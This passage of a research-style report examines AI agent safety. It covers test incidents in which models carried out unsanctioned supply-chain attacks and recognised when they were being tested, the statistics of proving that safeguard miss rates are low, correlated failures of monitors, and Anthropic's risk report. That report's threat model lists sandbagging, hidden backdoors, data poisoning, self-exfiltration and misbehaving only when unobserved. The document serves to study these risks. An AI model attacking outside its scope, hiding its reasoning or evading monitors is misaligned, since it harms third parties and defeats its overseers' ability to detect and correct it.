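GPT-5.5's zero is weaker evidence of safety than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so an easier target or a more capable version might have produced a different result. Newer models are not always safer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's previous models.

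The better-behaved Claude models were also more suspicious that they were being tested, which supports the institute's reading. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often. The later models were also better at identifying the test's purpose when researchers asked. They might therefore not hold back outside a test, even though the main reason they gave for holding back was that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

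Anthropic's best evidence for the other reading comes from its September work. Biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models on an evaluation kept out of training. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning also reduced biased reasoning on that evaluation. This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison between two released models, which differ in many ways, because the researchers deliberately changed the training. But the evaluation measures how a model reasons, not whether it attacks, and Anthropic says only that the exercises may account for some of the improvement.

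The size of the improvement is also in doubt. In Anthropic's own simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In the institute's simulation, the two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved less than three times as often as the newer models in Anthropic's test, but at least 60 times as often in the institute's. Anthropic's scenario had no permitted solution, which may explain much of the difference.

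Suspicion may also have made some results look worse, as it did for GLM 5.2 in the reproduction of the Hugging Face attack. A model may attack more freely if it thinks the target is simulated. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In 89% of the institute's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' responses were fabricated, so its 32% is particularly hard to interpret.

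Both readings could be true, and the published evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. A more direct check would be to suppress the newer models' internal signs of recognizing a test, as Anthropic did in its audit of Mythos 5, and see whether they attack more often.

The evidence against Mythos 5 is much firmer. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the original run from just before the attack, using simulated tools and an edited version of the agent's summary of its earlier work. After about four edits suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every run, even with 16 such edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

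Five other models in this experiment also frequently attacked after giving the right answer to the direct question. This strongly supports the criticism that questionnaires are a poor guide to how agents behave, since each model faced the same situation and only the format changed. It also suggests a problem for any safeguard that asks an agent to assess its own plan, because the agent may answer correctly and then ignore that answer when it returns to the task.

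### What incidents can and cannot show

One incident is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. Since July, developers can no longer argue that alignment training will keep an agent from attacking strangers to finish a test, or that separate sandboxes will keep hundreds of agents from working together, at least when these models run without their usual filters.

Detection was also late and often depended on luck. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed its own case, and found the January incident only because it was collecting files for someone else. The institute's alert came from monitoring intended for other purposes. Järviniemi and colleagues mention further incidents involving models from Meta and Google. The number of known incidents therefore depends on how hard organisations have looked, and a developer that has reported none may not have searched.

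It is hard to tell from the incidents how often agents act without permission. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could be well above or below that. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 5,000 times the second, but the two organisations counted different things, tested different mixtures of models and gave them different opportunities to misbehave. Someone citing only one of these rates, both from the same summer, could easily make the risk look alarming or reassuring.

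Like the honeypot results, these two numbers don't belong in the expected-harm formula for an agent that answers a company's email, because they come from tests in which agents were told to attack something, and some of those tests had no permitted solution. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and UK AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. It is plausible that attacks of this kind are unlikely in ordinary use, but less clear that the underlying habit of explaining away evidence that would stop a task is too, since an agent closing a company's accounts or cleaning up a database could also have it. We can't estimate from the incidents how often the habit would matter in that kind of work.

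The incidents also don't show how often a full set of safeguards would fail, because the tests were run with the filters off. They do show how much depended on people and systems outside the tests. A maintainer rejected the code in the institute's case, and the software registry's security systems removed the package in Anthropic's, though only after about an hour. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' argument for resilience, but developers would be unwise to count a stranger's caution as one of their safeguards.

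### Fixing the tests or fixing the agents

One view is that people configured these tests badly and should do it better. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos describes the Hugging Face attack as mainly a story about containment, in which long-established security practice still decides the outcome, and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's first three incidents. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a related point in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, and she worries that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incidents.

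Cotra disagrees about the solution. She told Sabin that only securing test environments is a "losing battle", because in six months agents will be much more capable and, if their motivations are the same, will try as hard as they can to find holes in the new defences. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of task that agents can manage would roughly triple in that time. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. She wants minimum standards, enforced on every developer, that would keep models from being motivated to cheat.

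The incidents depended partly on how the tests were configured. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and the institute's agents could not have reached real people without the access it gave them. But configuration can't explain why models behaved so differently in the same tests. In the institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. Some of that difference may come from capability, since a weaker model may fail before it can do harm.

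A test configuration that was acceptable with earlier models can also become an error as models improve, even if nobody changes it. UK AISI says that open internet access was common practice in such tests and that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. This supports Cotra's prediction more than McKerchar's confidence in established practice. So does the OpenAI case, the only one of the three in which agents broke out of an environment that the testers had meant to isolate.

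Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in Stokel-Walker's article that developers have enormous financial incentives to stop models from behaving like this and still can't. That is a good reason not to rely on better training alone. The dispute over the later Claude models is another reason, because even if training has fixed the problem, nobody can yet show that it has. Testers can check more directly whether a network connection is closed, so hardening the environment makes sense now, even if Cotra is right that it won't be enough for long.

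UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident, tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations.

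## How many trials does it take to show that a failure is rare?

Developers usually rerun the test after fixing an unsafe agent. But even if 100 runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be 3%. In the earlier worked example, the target was for safeguards to miss fewer than one harmful attempt in 36,500. Showing that they meet this target takes about 110,000 trials, even under ideal conditions.

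### The rule of three

Let *p* be the safeguards' true miss rate. They catch any one harmful attempt with probability 1 − p, so if attempts are independent, they catch *n* in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution of

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

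Taking natural logarithms turns this into n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

*highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If a method has no misses in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3 ÷ n. This is called the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but n trials can't show that.

The number of trials required is three divided by the target rate. The company in the worked example faced 100 harmful attempts a day, so the table also shows how long it would have to wait for the required number to occur naturally.

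| Target miss rate | Harmful attempts needed, all caught | Waiting time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 36,500 | 110,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in 3.6 million | 11 million | 300 years |

The last row is for a company that wants no more than a 1% chance of a missed attempt in a given year.

A single miss raises the requirement in the third row from 110,000 attempts to about 173,000. Safeguards that are good enough for the company can easily fail the 110,000-attempt test. If they miss one attempt in 100,000 on average, they are nearly three times as good as the company needs, but they have only a one-in-three chance of catching every attempt. To have a 95% chance of passing, they would have to be almost 60 times as good as required.

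### When some runs fail

A test with some failures gives a range of plausible rates instead of just an upper bound. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. One standard range, the 95% Wilson interval, contains every rate p for which

*|9/43 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 43)*

If p is the true rate, the observed share should differ from p by no more than the right-hand side about 95% of the time. Solving for p gives a range from about 11% to 35%.

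This range accounts only for chance variation between runs with the same model, challenges and permissions, not for differences between those tests and ordinary work. It also assumes the 43 runs were independent, which is doubtful because some of the challenges contained the same kind of mistake and one agent left behind accounts that later agents used.

Five other models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs of the same tests. Combined, those runs put the upper bound on the rate of such actions at about 7%. But the models averaged fewer than nine runs each, and nine runs without an unsanctioned action can't rule out a rate of 28%, which is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5. The tests therefore can't show that any one of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

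### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into this problem long before there were AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once.

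Finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement still requires very long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to a program whose failure rate had fallen steeply as its programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. The remaining bugs are hard to find because they rarely cause failures.

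Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give another rule of thumb. If observers know only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing, they should give it even odds of running for another *t* hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini accept that software can be extremely reliable, and they point to telephone switches that met very demanding targets for years. But they argue that engineers who achieved such reliability wouldn't know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

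The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

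That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. By the same calculation, estimating a miss rate of one in 36,500 to within 20% would take about 3.5 million harmful attempts. Kalra and Paddock also found that a few million miles could be enough to test the rate of injuries, which are about 70 times more common than deaths. Developers can likewise measure an agent's minor failures much sooner than its serious ones, although the two may have different causes.

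Safeguards for agents can be tested faster than cars or flight controllers. A car has to cover each mile at road speed, but a safeguard only has to act when an agent attempts something harmful, and testers can plant such attempts one after another. Butler and Finelli show that if a system receives one input a month in use, but testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the one-in-a-billion standard would take only about 16 days.

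So running 110,000 trials may be feasible. Anthropic already had records of more cybersecurity test runs than that when it searched them in July 2026. If each planted attempt took ten hours, 1,000 agents working in parallel would finish all 110,000 in about 46 days. It is harder to make the planted attempts good evidence about real ones.

### Why a clean record shows less than the formula suggests

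The formula assumes independent trials, but tests usually contain many near-copies. Suppose testers write 1,100 scenarios and make 100 small variations of each. If all 100 variations of a scenario always give the same result, the testers have only 1,100 independent trials. The upper bound is then about one in 370, not one in 36,500.

On the other hand, a small variation can change the result greatly, so repeating one version of a test many times is weak evidence about the others. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often small open models respond harmfully to particular requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that the model Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. They then had another AI model reword the request 25 times without trying to defeat the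 safeguards. For the worst rewording, the estimated chance was 19%.

Models and their uses also change. At 100 attempts a day, the company would replace the model several times before completing its three-year record. Each replacement makes the earlier trials less relevant, and so does each repair, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a reliability figure applies only to the conditions in which it was measured, and that nobody knew how to convert it for a different environment.

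Attackers make the average miss rate even less informative. Suppose one in every million possible attempts always gets through. A tester who samples 110,000 attempts at random has about a 10% chance of finding one that works. An attacker doesn't have to sample at random, and after finding one that works can repeat it or share it. The miss rate for attackers who use it would be 100%, even though the tester's figures were correct.

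Most companies would see too few real attempts to avoid these problems by counting only those. A company whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, with one harmful attempt per 100,000 tasks, would record about 37 attempts a year and need about 3,000 years to reach 110,000. Someone would also have to notice every attempt the monitor missed. Angell and colleagues point out that the AI judge in their experiments can make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might evade it. If a judge and a monitor overlook the same harmful actions, a test will record those misses as successes.

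### Safeguards that miss the same attempts

Developers could try to avoid testing for very low miss rates by combining several weaker safeguards. They could measure each layer with a few hundred trials and multiply the results. For two layers, the correct calculation is

*combined miss rate = first layer's miss rate × share of those misses that the second layer also misses*

Two layers that each miss 10% together let through 1% if their failures are independent, but 5% if the second misses half of what the first lets through. Testing each layer separately can't distinguish these cases, because each layer misses 10% in both.

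The difference grows as layers are added. Five such layers would meet the target of one in 36,500 if they were independent. But if each layer after the first misses half of what reaches it, five layers would let through one attempt in 160, and meeting the target would take 13.

The best-known test of independence comes from ordinary software. Some engineers had proposed having separate teams write several versions of a critical program and letting the versions vote on each answer, assuming the versions would rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They then ran all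 27 versions on a million random test cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases, so a common teacher can't explain the shared failures. Several of the students had made the same mistakes in geometry.

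Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli report that experiments by other researchers confirmed the main conclusion. The experiment covered one short program, and Knight and Leveson were careful to conclude only that having several versions might help much less than it would if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless.

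Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately developed systems tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 10% of harmful attempts are hard to detect, and that each of two safeguards misses 70% of those but only one in 30 of the rest. Suppose also that, on any given attempt, one safeguard's result doesn't influence the other's. Each safeguard misses 10% of attempts overall, but both miss the same 5%, nearly all of which are hard attempts.

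Safeguards for agents could be more varied than the students' programs. For example, a rule that blocks payments above $100 works very differently from an AI monitor that reads an agent's reasoning. But two AI monitors built on similar models are more likely to miss the same attempts. Different kinds of safeguards can also fail together, as alignment training and after-the-fact monitoring did when Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's attack.

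Testers have to run layers together to find out how much they overlap, and a short test can be misleading. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as evidence that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

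### Starting from prior knowledge

Testers seldom start out knowing nothing, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine test results with what they already believed. In the version that Littlewood and Strigini use, two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe the prior belief. They act like the results of earlier testing: *a* plays the part of past failures and *b* the part of past hours of running. If the system then runs for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

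*((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))^a*

With *a* set to 1, a developer who wants a 50% chance of another million hours without failure needs b + t₀ to equal a million. If the developer can test for only 1,000 hours, the other 999,000 have to come from the prior, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on what the developer believed before testing.

The same is true if the formula counts harmful attempts instead of hours. With a prior equivalent to 100,000 caught attempts, the developer would need to test only about 10,000 more, but would have to justify the prior.

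A company's past success is a weak justification for a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has worked in all *n* of its previous uses, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will work next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, that chance is 92%. The calculation assumes that the next product is similar to the previous ones, but AI companies release new models largely because those models can do things the old ones couldn't. A strong prior is easier to defend for a few lines of code that block a forbidden command, because people can read the code and work through the possible cases.

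### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Even when a model passes every test, some test questions may have come closer than others to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses those near misses to predict failures in much larger deployments.

Jones and colleagues first estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. For example, a query might usually get a refusal but have a one-in-1,000 chance of a harmful answer. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each probability *q* into a score, −log(−log q). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit that line and extend it to estimate how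 likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce the behaviour.

They tested the method mainly on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method was less accurate at predicting the chance that at least one response in a whole deployment would contain a particular harmful text. Even with 1,000 test queries, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

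This would still be much better than having no estimate. But the method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, and that attackers don't adapt. The experiments also tested forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test set, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. The experiments on power-seeking used multiple-choice questions, which are a poor guide to what an agent does with tools.

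Estimating the probability that a request produces a harmful answer takes many samples if harmful answers are rare. When Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and took its most likely answer to each, 1.6% of those answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. An answer that the altered copy gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as one-thousandth of an answer. With *k* answers, the estimate is

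*chance of harm ≈ (1/k) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under original ÷ probability under altered copy)*

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It works well only if the altered copy fails in the same ways as the original, because a small sample will probably miss any kind of failure that the copy rarely shows. Angell and colleagues tested small open models in single exchanges, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

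In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method splits a rare event into a series of less rare stages, just as nine successive one-in-ten chances multiply to one in a billion. They used very small models with one to four layers, and the "failure" was the model choosing a particular word or part of a word. Some older methods never found an example and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu's method was often the most accurate when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. The second kind of scoring is probably more appropriate for catastrophic harm.

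Developers also need realistic examples of rare failures to learn what to guard against. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, November 2026) tested methods for producing such examples on a tiny model with 0.8 billion parameters, and compared the results with the real rare behaviours in a billion of the model's responses. No method was accurate without a lot of computing. Writing special instructions for the model took little computing but produced unrepresentative examples, and more computing hardly helped after about 100,000 responses. Training on genuine examples eventually did better, but someone first had to find those examples by sampling the model many times. The test conditions were easy, because answers had at most 50 tokens and a simple text search could detect the behaviours. It is much harder to check whether an agent has sabotaged a week-long project.

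### Making the test harder than reality

Engineers often test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry. If agents' safeguards can withstand unusually difficult attempts, they should do even better against ordinary ones. Suppose that a planted attempt is *k* times as likely to get through as a real one. If the safeguards catch all *n* planted attempts, then

*highest plausible miss rate in real use ≈ 3 ÷ (k × n)*

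If k is ten, the company would need only 11,000 trials instead of 110,000. But it has to know k, and measuring k would require a good estimate of the real miss rate, which is what the company was trying to find out.

The bridge comparison also does not carry over well to software. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing with extra weight is informative because a bridge responds to weight fairly continuously, whereas software fails on particular combinations of events and often has no equivalent of weight. A monitor might catch an elaborate fraud and miss a simple one. An agent may also find a harder test easier to recognise as a test. If it then behaves more carefully, planted attempts could be less likely to succeed than real ones, and k would be below one. Harder tests are still good for finding weaknesses, because one miss is informative whatever the value of k.

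Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design systems that don't need extreme reliability from complex software. They cited British nuclear guidance that didn't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. Under that limit, the company with 100 harmful attempts a day would have to plan for three or four misses a year. To reduce that to one a year, it would have to reduce the number of attempts or add a separate protection that doesn't depend on the same software.

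## How do developers argue that their safeguards are sufficient?

Testing alone rarely shows that an agent's safeguards meet a demanding target, so developers have to argue from several kinds of weaker evidence. The formal version of this is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required one for each offshore oil installation since the early 1990s, following a fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform. Each operator has to work out what could go wrong on its own platform and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than just follow a checklist.

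### Three grounds for calling an agent safe

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues gave an early account of how safety cases could work for AI. The usual grounds for calling a model safe are that it can't do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. For much more powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues add a fourth, which is to defer to AI advisers that have proved credible.

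Suppose a bank wants an agent to process loan applications but worries that the agent might steal money. The bank could argue that the agent isn't skilled enough to break into the payment system, that a monitor would block any unauthorised transfer, or that the agent's training and record show it doesn't try to steal.

These arguments differ in how easy they are to test and how well they hold as models improve. Inability is the easiest to test, because the bank can ask the agent to break into a copy of the payment system and watch it fail, but the argument no longer holds once a better model succeeds. An argument from safeguards can still hold for that model, provided the miss rate stays low against an agent that may be looking for gaps. An argument from trust could in principle hold for even a very capable agent, but it is the hardest to establish, since an agent that was only pretending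 to be trustworthy would pass many of the same tests.

An argument for trust usually relies on an argument from inability. A developer trusts a model because tests and monitoring have found no terrible behavior, but that is informative only if the model couldn't have hidden such behavior. Anthropic's case for its own models has this structure.

### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic began with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. In February 2026 it began publishing regular reports under a new version of its frontier safety framework, starting with the first edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). In April it added an update for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. The August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long.

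| Date | Main models covered | Rated risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Low |

The September system card that gave the "low" rating was therefore following the August report, which had made the change on 14 August.

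The ratings are words, not probabilities, so nobody outside the company can tell how much worse "low" is than "very low", or compare either with a stated limit. In February Anthropic judged sufficiency differently, saying that the risks were low and that its continued work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business at the frontier let it do beneficial things. This standard differs from the one for an oil platform, because a company could pass a cost-benefit test with a risk that most people would find intolerable if it thought the benefits were large enough. The benefits Anthropic is weighing also depend on its own success.

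### The threat model

The misalignment section of the August report concerns a model that has extensive access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make serious harm more likely later. The immediate damage might be small. For example, if an agent falsified the results of a safety experiment, the harm would come when people relied on those results to release a more dangerous model.

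Anthropic has such an agent in mind. Model 2 is an unreleased model that staff use heavily for writing software and generating training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic considers it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The report lists eight pathways to catastrophe, which fall into pairs:

- **Safety research.** A model could hold back effort across the board, which researchers call sandbagging, or sabotage particular projects.
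- **Future models.** It could hide backdoors in code for a later misaligned model to use, or poison that model's training data.
- **Escape from control.** It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside Anthropic.
- **Other organisations.** It could undermine research at another AI developer, or decisions in a major government.

The August threat model leaves out honest mistakes. In February, Anthropic had counted a model that altered safety research "inadvertently" and listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings among the possible causes. The rating went up even though the definition had become narrower.

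Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the narrower definition leaves out too much. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he points to the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face attack. He argues that most of the harm there was incidental, including damage to the training process. Agents that were only trying to get a good score had corrupted work that a saboteur might have targeted. Anthropic can reasonably assess deliberate tampering separately, but a low risk rating for tampering doesn't show that careless agents with the same access pose little risk.

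### Eight claims

Anthropic defines a computation inside the model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable, fully informed person would consider the computation unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution. The computation doesn't have to be visible in anything the model writes or does.

The report first separates misalignment that arises naturally in training from misalignment that a person or another AI engineers deliberately. It then divides the natural kind into known and unknown. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it affects such a wide range of inputs that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions that testers could plausibly miss. For each kind,

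*risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

The last factor is close to a miss rate, except that it also gives credit for catching a problem late and limiting the damage. Anthropic doesn't put numbers into the formula. It supports a low total with eight claims, which in plain language are:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at hiding misbehaviour.
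2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive.
7. Anthropic has considered a sufficient range of threats.
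8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

For Claim 2, Anthropic accepts that its models misbehave, but attributes this to excessive determination to finish a task and has found no sign of a hidden goal. It adds that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect. It also hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5. Mowshowitz finds the claim reasonable if only catastrophic harm counts.

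Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3. Earlier models trained in similar ways showed no severe pervasive misalignment, and the alignment assessment, the set of tests and audits that each model goes through, found none either. Anthropic thinks these two findings make hidden misalignment "unlikely". It thinks the other two arguments make it "somewhat unlikely". One is that when Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their misbehaviour was easy to spot, though the company became less sure of this argument after the Hugging Face attack. The other is that a model is unlikely to develop such tendencies without showing them in training. Anthropic thinks all four together make hidden misalignment "very unlikely".

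Combining the four supports like this is fair if they are largely independent. But all of them depend on Anthropic noticing misalignment, so one blind spot could weaken all four.

The case for Claim 4 is similar but weaker, since context-dependent misalignment appears less often. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by one of the eight pathways, and that current models aren't capable enough. Mowshowitz doubts that narrow misalignment is much safer than the pervasive kind, because the context that triggers it could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, in which case tests wouldn't reveal it.

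The main argument for Claim 5 is that a model would probably have to try more than once to do serious harm, some of the attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then step in. To use invented numbers, if a model makes 20 attempts and monitoring has an independent 20% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one is 99%, so a weak monitor would be good enough. But if the model can tell when it is unobserved and acts only then, the chance per attempt might be 1%, and the chance of catching at least one falls to 18%.

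Even detecting misbehaviour might not lead anyone to step in. Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour from its models, and Mowshowitz questions whether dangerous misbehaviour would look different enough to stand out. He is also unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself to outside computers, or limit the damage afterwards.

He rejects Claim 6 because Anthropic's detection methods would already have failed if a model were misaligned across a wide range of situations without the company knowing. Anthropic shouldn't then expect the same methods to prevent the harm. It claims only that prevention is "somewhat likely", but even that seems generous, because the safeguards would have to work when the company's understanding of its model was most wrong.

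Claim 7 is the hardest to support with evidence. Anthropic has thought carefully about what could go wrong, and these are the pathways it found. Mowshowitz compares them to exam questions that a student has seen in advance. In his view, having answers to eight known threats is little evidence of how the company would handle a ninth. For Claim 8, Anthropic argues that inserting a capable backdoor unnoticed would be difficult and that few people would have a motive to do it. Because the kinds of risk add up, the total can't be lower than the largest of them. Mowshowitz points out that a "low" rating for engineered misalignment would by itself have ruled out a "very low" overall rating.

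### If the models can hide misbehaviour

Claim 1 is about covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate and control it. Anthropic's evidence is that the models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at chosen moments.

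Anthropic relies on Claim 1 to interpret the evidence for most of the factors in the risk formula, though the claim isn't itself a factor. The company treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there was none. If its models could hide sabotage, an honest model and a dangerous one might leave the same record. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

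It lists four limitations. Three concern things it may be unable to see: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, models may recognise tests more often, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful. The fourth is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, though he finds some of the evidence for it unpersuasive. A model that was good at hiding things might also hide that ability when tested for covert capabilities. Some evidence from inside the models helps, because it doesn't depend on what they write.

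There are also signs that the claim is getting weaker. In April, Anthropic reported that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing. According to Mowshowitz, the August report disclosed that training had put considerable grading pressure on models' written reasoning. In the small Gemini training run that Google described in October, the model left a larger share of its shortcuts unmentioned after an accidental penalty of this kind. Lindsey's December account of Mythos 5.2's unwritten reasoning is another sign. The August evidence for Claim 1 therefore can't simply be applied to the models that replaced Mythos 5, though none of this shows that a Claude model is hiding a dangerous goal.

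### How much a clean record should reassure

A short calculation shows what Claim 1 is worth. Let *p* be the chance, before any testing, that a model is seriously misaligned, and *d* the chance that testing and monitoring would detect it if it were. Suppose that nobody finds anything and that the process never raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule then gives

*chance of serious misalignment after a clean record = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)*

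If 50 of 1,000 models are seriously misaligned, p is 5%. Detection that succeeds 90% of the time finds 45 of them. That leaves five bad models among the 955 with clean records, or about 0.5%, so a clean record cuts the risk by a factor of nearly ten. Detection that succeeds only 30% of the time finds 15 and leaves 35 among 985, or about 3.6%, so a clean record cuts the risk by less than a third.

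| Chance before testing | After a clean record, 90% detection | After a clean record, 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 15% |

All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has a well-founded figure for p, and researchers who disagree about how difficult alignment is would start from very different rows. d is no easier to estimate. Developers can plant misaligned models and see whether their auditors catch them, but they need the detection rate for models that became misaligned naturally and are capable enough to matter.

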